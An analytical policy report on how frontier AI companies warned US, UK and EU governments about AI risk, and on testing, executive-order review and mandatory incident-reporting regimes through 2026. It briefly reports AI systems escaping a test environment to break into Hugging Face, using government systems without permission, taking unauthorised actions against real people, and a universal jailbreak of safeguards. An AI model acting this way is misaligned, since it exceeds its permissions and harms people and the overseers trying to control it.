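Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, appeared before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 16 May 2023, six months after the company released ChatGPT. He told the senators that "if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong". He proposed a federal agency that would license any AI project above a certain level of capability and could revoke the licence. He also called for independent audits and for safety standards, including tests of whether a model could copy itself and escape. Senator Dick Durbin remarked that it was unusual for a company to ask for regulation. Altman said he held no equity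 in OpenAI and did not want the rules to burden small companies. But licensing can protect companies that are already ahead of their competitors, as OpenAI then was.

Two weeks later Altman signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, along with Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and hundreds of researchers. It said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement was short enough that people who disagreed about much else could endorse it, but its brevity also left officials with little to use, because it gave no probability or date for the danger and proposed no particular law.

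Amodei's testimony to the same subcommittee in July 2023 was much more specific. Anthropic had spent six months working with biosecurity experts to find out whether its models could help someone make a biological weapon. Some of the necessary steps require knowledge that isn't in textbooks or on the internet. Amodei said existing models could fill in some of those steps, though incompletely and unreliably. Extrapolating from the trend, he saw a substantial risk that models would fill in all of them within two to three years. He said Anthropic had already briefed a number of US officials on the study, who all found the results "disquieting".

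Amodei gave the same warning in private and in public. Officials had already heard about the study in private. At the hearing, he shared the conclusion and the forecast and said that the briefings had happened, but he left out the dangerous details. This is close to the compromise described in the previous section, in which a company hides what would help an attacker but not how worried it is. Mentioning the briefings also gave the senators a way to check the claim, because they could ask those officials what they had heard, though it would have been a better check if he had named them.

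Amodei's forecast of two to three years, made in July 2023, meant some time between mid-2025 and mid-2026. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would meaningfully help people with basic technical training make such weapons. That roughly fits the forecast, although being unable to rule out such help is weaker than what Amodei had predicted, and Anthropic was judging its own model.

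### Altman's change of position on licensing

On 8 May 2025 Altman testified to the Senate Commerce Committee at a hearing about winning the AI race. The chairman, Ted Cruz, asked how harmful it would be for the United States to adopt a heavy-handed system of prior approval like the European Union's. Altman, who had proposed a federal licence two years earlier, answered that it would be "disastrous".

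Altman may have come to think that a federal licence would be slow and clumsy, and that Chinese companies would catch up while American ones waited for approval. It is less plausible that he changed his mind about the danger. Two years of widespread chatbot use had passed without a catastrophe, but OpenAI's own reports had become more alarming. In February 2025 the company wrote that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats.

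In 2023 Democrats controlled the Senate and the subcommittee was collecting ideas for regulation. By 2025 Republicans were in charge and President Trump had revoked the previous administration's executive order on AI. A witness who wanted to keep influence would have had reason to drop the licence proposal. The change in politics can't be the whole explanation, though, because OpenAI had already opposed SB 1047, the California safety bill, in August 2024, before the election.

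OpenAI's interests had changed as well. A licensing requirement might have kept rivals out in 2023, but by 2025 it would have delayed OpenAI's own releases while several competitors were close behind. This explanation fits the timing best, but a company always has some interest that could be cited, so the same kind of explanation could be given for a change at almost any time.

The senators had also asked Altman different questions. Someone could favour a licence for a few extremely capable systems and still oppose the broad scheme that Cruz described. Altman's answer in 2025 doesn't prove that he had abandoned the narrower idea, although he didn't defend it when he had an obvious chance to.

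### January to August 2026

Amodei wrote most of the long public warnings of 2026. His 20,000-word essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) set out the risks of powerful AI and attacked "doomerism", by which he meant thinking about those risks in a quasi-religious way. He wrote that some of the least sensible voices had become the most prominent in 2023 and 2024 and had called for extreme actions without the evidence to justify them. Kahn (2026), in the Fortune article *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, found the remedies more worth reading than the warnings.

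By June the requests had become much stronger. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei argued that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model had put the risks to cybersecurity beyond doubt and that biological risks might soon follow. He wanted regulation modelled on aviation rules. Qualified third parties would test large models for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control and automated research that could speed up the other dangers, and the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), Amodei thought President Trump's executive order, which created only a voluntary review, should go further.

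Amodei said he hadn't pressed for binding tests earlier because the risks in 2023 and 2024 were still too vague for anyone to write good rules, so Anthropic settled on transparency, meaning laws that make developers disclose their safety procedures and tests. But in July 2023 he had told the Senate that new models should have to pass rigorous safety tests before release, and he had used the same comparison with aircraft. Anthropic seems to have asked for binding tests, retreated to transparency when they looked unattainable or premature, and then asked for them again.

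The timing of the June statements drew suspicion. The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks, then releasing bigger models* (2026) reports that Anthropic submitted confidential paperwork for a share sale on 1 June, released Claude Fable 5, its most capable public model, on 9 June, and published Amodei's essay on 10 June. OpenAI submitted its own paperwork on 8 June, the same day that Altman and his chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed an international body with the power to slow frontier development. The article offers a charitable reading, in which both companies want rules that bind their competitors too, and a less charitable one, in which they give up nothing by publishing a warning and their real commitment is to the share sale.

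In the same month OpenAI published a more detailed plan, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. It would make a federal evaluation compulsory before release, a marked change from the earlier "disastrous". But the Institute for Security and Technology's markup of the plan (2026) found that the evaluator could not block a release, and that developers could go ahead if it missed a deadline. The requirement would therefore depend on the evaluator having enough staff, and the one OpenAI had in mind was the Commerce Department's thinly funded testing centre.

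The July letter, "Pacing the Frontier", came from staff as well as executives. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the signers included Amodei, Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them, said they wanted the option of a pause but not a pause itself. Nolan links the letter to an incident that month in which OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The letter also came soon after the government had forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 for several weeks.

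More than 100 companies signed a letter on cyber defence in August. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI, Anthropic, others urge cyber defense action as AI models improve* reports that they asked organisations to fix old weaknesses in their software, governments to coordinate communication about threats, and leading AI companies to give access, money and training to people who defend critical infrastructure. They also predicted more numerous and more complicated attacks within months, a claim that readers can later check. The letter was easy for a company to sign because none of the reported requests would have limited what a developer may build, and some would bring AI companies new users. The advice to fix old software is still sound.

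### The autumn calls for a slowdown

Employees spoke more bluntly in early September. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quotes Pachocki's view that no developer had solved alignment (getting a model to pursue the goals its developers intend) and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Jacob Coxon, the researcher who gave up equity on leaving Anthropic, said neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and was staying, agreed with Coxon about the danger and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. Hubinger thought Anthropic was trying its best but said it did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

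In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. First, he wrote that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors, had made progress drastically faster since about the summer. Second, he pointed to the Hugging Face incident. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, a group of AI agents as badly aligned as OpenAI's had been, but more capable, could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company with access like an employee's, that companies in democracies agree on standards and limits, and that governments seek agreements with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to the evaluator proposal.

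He also explained why he had not supported a slowdown in 2023. He said models were then too weak to act coherently in the world, so studying their alignment would have been like doing human psychology on bacteria, and nobody could say what the extra time was for. This is the clearest account of a changed position in the public record, because he identifies the fact that changed and readers can judge whether it justifies his new position.

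*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei published at 10 a.m. and that his rivals agreed within hours. Musk wrote "Dario is right" an hour later, Altman agreed at 12.30 p.m. and Hassabis backed the direction at 7 p.m. Musk had also signed the March 2023 call for a moratorium and then carried on building, although Berkowitz describes him as having stayed out of previous industry-wide calls for a slowdown. That history is a reason to be cautious about how much a quick endorsement is worth.

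David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House AI adviser who co-chairs the president's science council, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down voluntarily. He wrote that if they didn't, it would show that the proposal was a bid for regulatory capture or an election-season trick. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he wanted product liability, meaning lawsuits over harm, to discipline the companies instead of an approval regime. He told CBS News that the reaction was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, 2026). It was fair to ask the companies for a sacrifice that would show they were sincere, but less fair to treat failure to slow down as proof of bad faith. A company might sincerely want everyone to slow down and still think that slowing alone would only give the lead to someone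 less careful. Amodei had also written that some forms of coordination were legally difficult without government support.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) turned the idea into five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement, and pacing. He still rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) describes the speed limit as a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model could help develop the next one. Amodei also suggested that the government should be able to block training as well as releases. Also on 30 November, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to humans, with developers proving their safeguards work before crossing each threshold.

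Sacks replied that this was obvious regulatory capture. He argued that the big companies, which sell a single family of models, can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, but the many small firms that build custom models cannot. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that he objected to a proposed threshold of 10^25 computing operations, about a hundredth of what leading models use. It is also a tenth of California's threshold. His objection is strongest for audits and risk assessments, which cost a small company almost as much as a large one. It is weaker for the 60- to 90-day wait, which would mainly affect the leading companies, although a rule that slows everyone may also help the leader stay ahead.

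Other parts of the November proposal don't fit the capture theory well. A company seeking capture would want one federal law that replaces stricter state laws and protects it from lawsuits. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei saying that a federal bill should mostly be "a floor rather than a ceiling", and that complying with it should not shield companies from liability. But *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reported that in October Anthropic had put forward a bill that would have overridden state AI laws, and that one of its senior policy staff then backed away from parts of it. The company says it opposes overriding state laws unless rigorous federal rules replace them. It is unclear whether the October bill or the November essay better reflects its intentions.

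The two companies' positions on government control over releases have moved as follows.

| Date | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | A federal licence that the government can revoke | Safety tests that models must pass before release |
| 2025 | Prior approval would be "disastrous" | Transparency laws such as SB 53 |
| June 2026 | Compulsory evaluation, with no power to block | Compulsory tests, with power to block or reverse a release |
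| November 2026 | Shared limits, with safeguards proved before each threshold | Power to block training and releases, and a wait between models |

### What Anthropic told investors

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must first file a registration statement, known as Form S-1. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) became public on 26 October. *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 17 November, offers 825 million shares at an estimated $70 to $78 each, or roughly $58 billion to $64 billion. Its cover refers buyers to a section on risk factors.

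The legal stakes are much higher for a registration statement than for an essay. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can sue if the statement contains an untrue statement of a material fact or omits one needed to avoid misleading readers. They can recover losses up to the shares' offering price without proving that the company intended to deceive them. In principle, that puts the whole $58 billion or more at stake, far above California's $1 million cap. Wilful falsehood in a registration statement is also a crime.

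Investors who lose money because a company hid a danger have a strong case, but hardly anyone sues because a danger in the risk section never materialised. Lawyers therefore tend to list every risk they can think of. A risk's inclusion is weak evidence of how likely the company thinks it is, and readers can learn more from its prominence and wording.

In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026), a blogger who is himself very worried about extinction, concluded that Anthropic's October filing mentioned existential risk only briefly and played down the danger "quite a lot". He also found that the core of the business plan was "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, and that Anthropic expected to lose to its rivals without it. Six weeks before the filing, Amodei had written that recursive self-improvement should be pursued "very carefully, if at all".

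Both statements can be honest. A company may believe that a technique is dangerous and also that it will lose if it alone gives the technique up, which is why it would ask for a rule that binds everyone. The difference in emphasis still matters. Someone who read only the essay would think that Anthropic might abandon self-improvement, but Mowshowitz's summary of the filing suggests that it couldn't do so without losing to competitors. The filing is probably the better guide to what the company will do if no such law passes.

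### Warnings as evidence in court

On 12 November, four non-profits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, using the companies' public warnings against them. Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, reports that the non-profits want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models. They cite cyberattacks by AI systems and the companies' own acknowledgments that the technology might someday destroy humanity. They argue in the complaint that no other industry may treat building products "that could kill us all" as inevitable. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) explains that they sued under California's Unfair Competition Law and count recursive self-improvement and the development of superintelligence among the practices they call unlawful. No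 court had ruled on the claims when that article appeared on 13 November.

Whatever its outcome, this suit gives company lawyers a reason to edit future essays. A warning shows that a company knew about a danger, which can make it look reckless if the danger materialises. This legal risk gives the speaker something to lose, but it doesn't make warnings more believable, because it falls mainly on honest speakers. A company whose model is dangerous is more likely to end up in court over actual harm, where its earlier warning would count against it, than a company that exaggerates the danger of a safe model. Lawsuits of this kind could therefore discourage honest warnings more than false ones.

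### The response in Washington

The September calls produced a voluntary accord, which the companies signed at the White House on 29 September. VandeHei and Allen point out that by the end of November there were no new laws and no real enforcement. ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) reported that Trump dismissed talk of risks to humanity as a "HOAX" designed to help China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had already ruled out a pause, saying China wouldn't join it.

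The warnings themselves annoyed some officials. Curi describes lawmakers who complained that executives alternated between promising prosperity and predicting doom, sometimes in the same appearance. Senator Bernie Moreno wrote to Amodei about his "panic-inducing commentary". Warnings meant to produce regulation can evidently make some legislators less willing to listen. The public warnings may still have had some effect. The accord came 17 days after Amodei's first essay and included steps similar to his proposal for evaluators. But it also came after the Hugging Face break-in and five weeks before midterm elections in which AI was an issue, and we can't separate those causes using the public statements alone.

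Motives are just as hard to infer from what executives say. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press (via ABC News) that talk of existential risk draws attention away from present harms such as the military use of AI. An Anthropic spokesperson pointed out that the company had been calling for regulation for years. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argues that sincerity matters less than people suppose, because even if Amodei's concern is genuine, he runs the company that is winning the race and preparing to sell shares, and the industry shouldn't be left to police itself.

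What the companies gave up is better evidence. Altman said in September that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. But Axios had reported shortly before that OpenAI was at an earlier stage of the process than Anthropic, so it may have given up little by waiting. In his November essay, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had pushed back its release schedule and delayed pre-training, the first and longest stage of building a model, by six weeks. That at least partly answered Sacks's dare. But Anthropic had never published the original schedule, so only its own staff and any evaluators with access to its plans could tell how much of the delay was due to safety.

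## Confidential channels: closed meetings, government testing and required reports

Much of what governments learn from AI companies never appears in an essay or a hearing. Companies share it in invitation-only meetings or in confidential reports required by law, or officials discover it by testing unreleased models. Outsiders usually find out late and in pieces, from official summaries, people who attended the meetings and, in 2026, a lawsuit over government records.

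### The closed meetings of 2023

On 4 May 2023 Vice President Kamala Harris met the chief executives of Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic at the White House. President Joe Biden dropped in and told them that their work had enormous potential and enormous danger. The White House released a video of that remark and a written summary of the meeting, which listed what officials wanted from the companies, including more openness about their systems and better protection against attackers. The summary called the discussion frank but attributed no warning to any of the four companies, so the public knows almost nothing about what they told the government that day.

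Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met Altman, Hassabis and Amodei in Downing Street on 24 May. This time the two sides issued a joint statement, which said they had discussed risks ranging from disinformation to "existential threats". Six days later all three executives signed the public statement about extinction, so they seem to have told Sunak much the same about that risk as they told the public. But the joint statement only listed topics. It doesn't show how likely the executives said a catastrophe was or what they asked Sunak to do about it, which are the points on which a company would be most tempted to vary its message.

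The Senate's meetings were much larger. Between September and December 2023, Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, and three colleagues held nine closed "AI Insight Forums". More than 60 senators came to the first, where the guests included Altman, Musk and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. Senators could not question the speakers from the floor. Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, objected that technology billionaires could address senators in private without facing hard questions. Josh Hawley, a Republican, stayed away and said Congress shouldn't ask monopolists how to make them richer. Schumer's side answered that senators needed to learn about AI and would learn better without cameras.

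An exchange that leaked to The Washington Post supports Schumer a little. Tristan Harris, who runs a non-profit critical of the technology industry, told the room that his team had spent $800 stripping the safeguards from a freely available Meta model, which then gave instructions for making a biological weapon. Zuckerberg replied that such instructions were already on the internet. Senators heard a specific claim about catastrophic risk, immediately followed by the company's answer. But nobody could test either claim on the spot, and senators could not ask Zuckerberg aloud how complete the instructions were.

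Schumer also asked the guests whether the government should have a role in regulating AI, and they all raised their hands. They risked nothing by doing so and committed to no particular rule, so the gesture is close to a textbook case of cheap talk. The forums weren't committee proceedings and nobody was under oath, so a false statement there probably carried no legal penalty. Schumer's office later published participants' written statements, including those for a December session on "doomsday scenarios", but did not publish a transcript of the discussions.

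### What testing tells a government

Government testing lets officials try a model themselves, rather than only hear the company describe it in a meeting. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to such testing in August 2024, when they signed memorandums with the US AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI. Communications of the ACM's *OpenAI, Anthropic to Share their Models with the U.S. Government* reported that the institute would get new models before and after their public release. The Congressional Research Service notes that the agreements did not provide for telling the public about the tests and did not cover other frontier developers. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed new testing agreements with the Commerce Department in May 2026, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026).

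The institute did publish some results. It released joint reports with its British counterpart on a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 and on OpenAI's o1 a month later. Both reports gave the models' scores on hacking exercises, and the first said that testers had got round Claude's safeguards in most of the cases they tried. Companies would not choose to draw attention to a finding like that, which is a good reason to have someone else write the report.

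In September 2025 the companies described some of the testers' findings themselves. Government researchers working with Anthropic had discovered a universal jailbreak, a single method that defeats a model's safeguards on many kinds of request, and standard detection tools missed it. CyberScoop reported that the flaw was so severe that Anthropic restructured its entire system of safeguards instead of patching it. Anthropic acknowledged the flaw without explaining how to exploit it, in line with coordinated disclosure. But it also chose which findings to mention, so outsiders can't tell how many serious flaws the testers found that year.

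UK AISI has no legal power to demand a model either. Sunak announced in June 2023 that the leading developers would give Britain early or priority access, but Politico reported in April 2024 that most of them had still not let the institute test models before release. Cooperation has since deepened, and in 2025 OpenAI gave British testers its internal policy guidance and the models it uses to monitor safety. UK AISI also publishes results that embarrass the institute itself. According to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026), the institute disclosed that two American models had taken 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during its own tests.

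Nuclear weapons are a special case because Anthropic's staff can't simply write and grade their own test of whether Claude reveals dangerous knowledge. US law treats information about nuclear weapon design as classified from the moment anyone produces it, so the staff aren't allowed to know the right answers. In 2024 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for the US nuclear stockpile, began testing Claude models in a top-secret environment. Neither Anthropic nor the NNSA has published the questions, the answers or how worried the agency was.

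They did describe one product of the work. NNSA gave Anthropic a list of signs that distinguish dangerous conversations from harmless ones, such as a student's question about reactors. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a program that screens conversations. In August 2025 the company reported that, in a trial on artificial conversations, the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful ones and flagged none of the harmless ones. Readers can use these numbers to judge the safeguard, but not the danger it guards against. The government also knew more about the hazard than Anthropic did, the reverse of the usual situation, so the company had to take the government's word.

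### The steps in Executive Order 14409

Executive Order 14409, which followed Anthropic's warnings about Claude Mythos Preview, was meant to turn occasional testing into a standing procedure. The order's text in the Federal Register provides for these steps:

1. Security agencies develop the classified benchmark of hacking ability and set the score at which a model counts as "covered".
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building qualifies. The NSA director decides, after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the head of the government's civilian cybersecurity agency.
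3. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", under agreed terms on confidentiality, security and intellectual property.
4. The developer and the government together choose the trusted partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen critical infrastructure.
5. The developer releases the model to the public when it likes.

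The 30 days in the order end when a model is released to trusted partners, though press accounts often describe them as ending at public release. The partner stage has no fixed length, so the public might wait considerably longer. An earlier draft of the order would have had developers hand over models up to 90 days before release, according to a Politico report cited by SiliconANGLE (2026).

The law firm WilmerHale tells clients in *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* that the order's provisions may spread into procurement standards and contracts. A company that sells to federal agencies might then lose business if it refused a "voluntary" review.

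The review is a narrow way to warn a government because only hacking ability makes a model "covered". A model that could coach someone through making a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking wouldn't qualify, so its developer would have to brief officials separately or go to CAISI. Companies that take part can expect more probing questions about a model's design, its training data and the results of their own attack tests, according to the Congressional Research Service. It adds that gathering sensitive details of many models in federal systems could make those systems a target.

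### The framework nobody published

Officials had until 1 August to write the framework that governs the review. On 3 August the White House announced that it had met the deadline, but it wouldn't say what the framework contained or who had seen it, as Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The order classifies the benchmark but not the framework, which many policymakers had expected to read. A White House official told Axios that the government had no obligation to broadcast something just because it was unclassified.

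At a briefing the next day, officials told companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic that the framework would stay private, according to Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) adds that officials promised a public event to promote the framework.

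Most of what outsiders know about the framework's contents comes from people familiar with those briefings. It reportedly covers closed models, which developers don't release for download, if they are state of the art and pose a national security risk. One of Nolan's sources said officials had not clearly defined "state of the art" or "national security risk". Officials from several agencies conduct the review, and companies are to submit models that are nearly ready to launch. This timing saves testers from examining a version that will soon change, but by then a developer may have known about a danger for months.

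During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment, and the company's own employees may have only limited access to it. If so, a developer that submits its best system could lose up to a month of using it for its own research. Volunteering would then be modest evidence that the company takes the review seriously, since a company that didn't would have little reason to accept the delay.

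Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, are exempt for now, though Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reported that officials were considering whether to include them. The framework also has no process for companies to tell the public about real-world incidents that an advanced model causes before its release, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Even the companies that officials had consulted were working largely from memory.

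Defenders of the secrecy told Mitchell that it protected national security and that the document was still evolving. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, accepted that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark, but said, "There is no good reason to hide how the program works." I think this distinction is right. A developer that knew the test questions could train a model to score just below the threshold, and attackers could learn from a list of trusted partners which firms held an unreleased model. Rules about how long the review lasts or who conducts it seem harder to exploit.

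Smaller firms complained that they couldn't easily decide whether to volunteer for a process that nobody had explained to them. Some open-source developers feared that customers would prefer closed models that appeared to have the government's approval. But exemption may also help firms that are trying to catch up, because they face fewer hurdles. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime".

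On 9 September, 28 organisations, ranging from Public Citizen and the Center for American Progress on the left to Americans for Prosperity on the right, asked the president to publish the framework. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) accepted that officials might need to withhold some portions, but argued that sharing the framework only with the largest companies could enable regulatory capture. Three of those companies had already edited the draft rules for reviewing their own models, and smaller rivals could not see the changes.

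### What the records lawsuit uncovered

Protect Democracy, a non-profit, requested the framework on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to federal records unless an exemption applies. It sued on 1 September. Its *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026) argues that the value of the records is "measured in weeks" because new models were already going through the secret review. The group's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) says the executive branch is choosing which companies can release products and which customers get access. The claim about releases overstates an order that leaves those decisions to developers, but the claim about customer access turned out to be more accurate.

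The White House science office first released 132 pages. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found that nearly everything was redacted except the names of two officials who had taken part in the discussions. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the parties then reached an agreement over key documents, but the government declined to produce them. In a letter of 30 October, the government withheld all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total.

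The government did have to supply an index of what it was withholding, and Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises it. The framework is a seven-page document dated 31 July. Another 28 records are messages telling AI companies which trusted partners officials had cleared to receive a model early. The government said it withheld these messages because it drew the partners' names from confidential customer lists submitted to the national cyber director's office. The earliest message is dated 25 June, five weeks before the framework was finished, so officials were clearing recipients before they had settled the rules.

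The trusted partners therefore seem to come largely from the developers' own customers. This may be the fastest way to protect hospitals and banks, since the developers already have contracts with them. It also means that a company can warn the government that its model is dangerous and get official approval to supply it to customers before anyone else gets it. Officials should consider that benefit when they judge how sincere the warning was.

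The government withheld the framework under an exemption that protects only properly classified information, although the official who spoke to Axios in August had seemed to treat it as unclassified. Officials may have classified it later. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, who had filed his own records request, argued that final agency decisions like this one are "textbook public records". Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the exemptions in the documents it reviewed for its 6 November report.

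### Disputes over who is told

In September 2026 the US government asked to test new models before UK AISI sees them. This order makes some sense, because the country that hosts a developer will want to secure its own networks first if a model can break into government networks, and each additional tester is another place from which the model could leak. But going second could make the British test nearly useless. If the US took its full 30 days and the developer then released on schedule, British testers might have only a few days to find flaws that the developer could still fix.

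The public would lose something as well, because Britain is readier to publish its results.

The American testers' independence is also in doubt. ABC News reported in November that CAISSI staff were informally answering to a White House office, based on the accounts of two former officials it did not name because they feared repercussions for current staff. This fits with an earlier story from The Information, relayed by Reuters, that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited Michael Kratsios and Sean Cairncross to co-manage the centre about six months before. Kratsios runs the White House science office and Cairncross is the national cyber director. Their offices were among those that refused to release the framework.

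CAISSI has little leadership of its own to resist pressure. The Commerce Department hired a director in April and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The head of CAISSI's parent institute now runs both. In August members of Congress began asking why the centre had suddenly stopped publishing its reports. By then OpenAI had asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. A company trying to escape all scrutiny would be unlikely to do that, although OpenAI might also prefer a single federal tester to many state regulators.

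A company's private warning to CAISI could fail to prompt action even if nobody alters a finding. If the centre's staff confirmed that a model was dangerous but the White House preferred not to act, the staff have no permanent director to argue their case, and they no longer publish reports in which the public could read the finding.

### Reports that the law requires

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required AI developers to send incident reports to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which is better known for handling wildfires and earthquakes. Developers also send the office summaries of the risks from using their models internally. These summaries cover whatever assessment the company has made, so the state receives the company's conclusions but not the model or the test data. The company's own staff are probably the best check on a false summary, because the law protects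 certain employees who report catastrophic dangers to the authorities.

Members of the public can't request either kind of report, but the office may pass incident reports to the governor, the legislature or the federal government, and from 2027 it must publish an anonymised, combined account of incidents each year. There are so few large developers that readers might still guess who was involved, which gives the office a reason to say very little. The annual account doesn't have to include the summaries of internal-use risk, so a company could tell California every three months that a model it was using internally was becoming more dangerous, and the state would have no duty to tell the public.

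Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing to amendments that brought it close to California's law. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with California's usual 15 days, so New York officials are likely to learn of many incidents before California's do, unless lives are in immediate danger. The fine for a false statement is up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A new office in the state's financial regulator will publish an annual report.

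The European Union's AI Act goes further by requiring developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce risks and to report serious incidents. Developers can show they are complying by following a code of practice that the European Commission published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. By about the time a model goes on the European market, signatories send the Commission's AI Office a report describing the model's risks and explaining why the company considers them acceptable.

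The code's deadlines for reporting incidents depend on the harm. A company has two days if its model may have seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of a model, ten for a death and fifteen for most other serious harm. The Commission can also demand documents and evaluate a model itself. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for offences such as giving misleading answers to a formal request. A company with a turnover of $10 billion could be fined up to $300 million, compared with California's maximum of $1 million per violation.

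The reports stay confidential. Signatories publish summaries only where necessary to assess or reduce the risks, and they can remove sensitive details. The duty to send a model report is also tied to the European market, so a model that a company uses only for research inside its own laboratories will generally not need one. Companies may now be limiting their most dangerous models to this internal use.

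In October, the White House announced a reporting rule of its own after Anthropic disclosed that a model in testing had used government and other systems without permission. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) broke the news in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*. *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) explains that the president's AI task force now regards reporting and fixing such incidents as a national security obligation for every AI company. The task force's statement specified no penalty or means of enforcement. A statement alone probably cannot create a legal duty, but a company that wants federal contracts, or early approval for its customers, would be unwise to ignore it.

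### Duty, checks, penalties and publication

| Channel | Duty to report | Whether the recipient can check | Penalty for a false statement | What reaches the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed meetings of 2023 | None | Hardly at all | Section 1001 at the White House; probably none at the Senate forums or Downing Street | Official summaries, written statements, leaks |
| Testing by CAISSI | None | Yes, by running the model | Section 1001 | Some reports, until they stopped in 2026 |
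| Testing by UK AISI | None | Yes, by running the model | No specific penalty | Frequent reports |
| Review under Executive Order 14409 | None | Yes, for hacking ability | Section 1001 | No framework or results so far |
| California's SB 53 | Yes | Very little, except through employees | Up to $1 million per violation | Anonymised annual account of incidents from 2027 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Yes, from 2027 | Depends on a new office | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Annual report |
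| EU AI Act and code of practice | Yes | Yes, through documents and evaluations | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million for misleading answers to formal requests | Summaries, where necessary |

In the United States, federal testers can run a model only if its developer agrees, and they can't require the company to report a danger. California can require a report but has no right of access to the model. A company that wanted to hide a danger could decline the tests and send California a bland summary, and would mainly have to worry about its own employees revealing it. The European Commission can hold companies to a legal duty to report and has the power to check what they say, but the most important evidence is on computers in America, and an official in Brussels may not know what to ask for.

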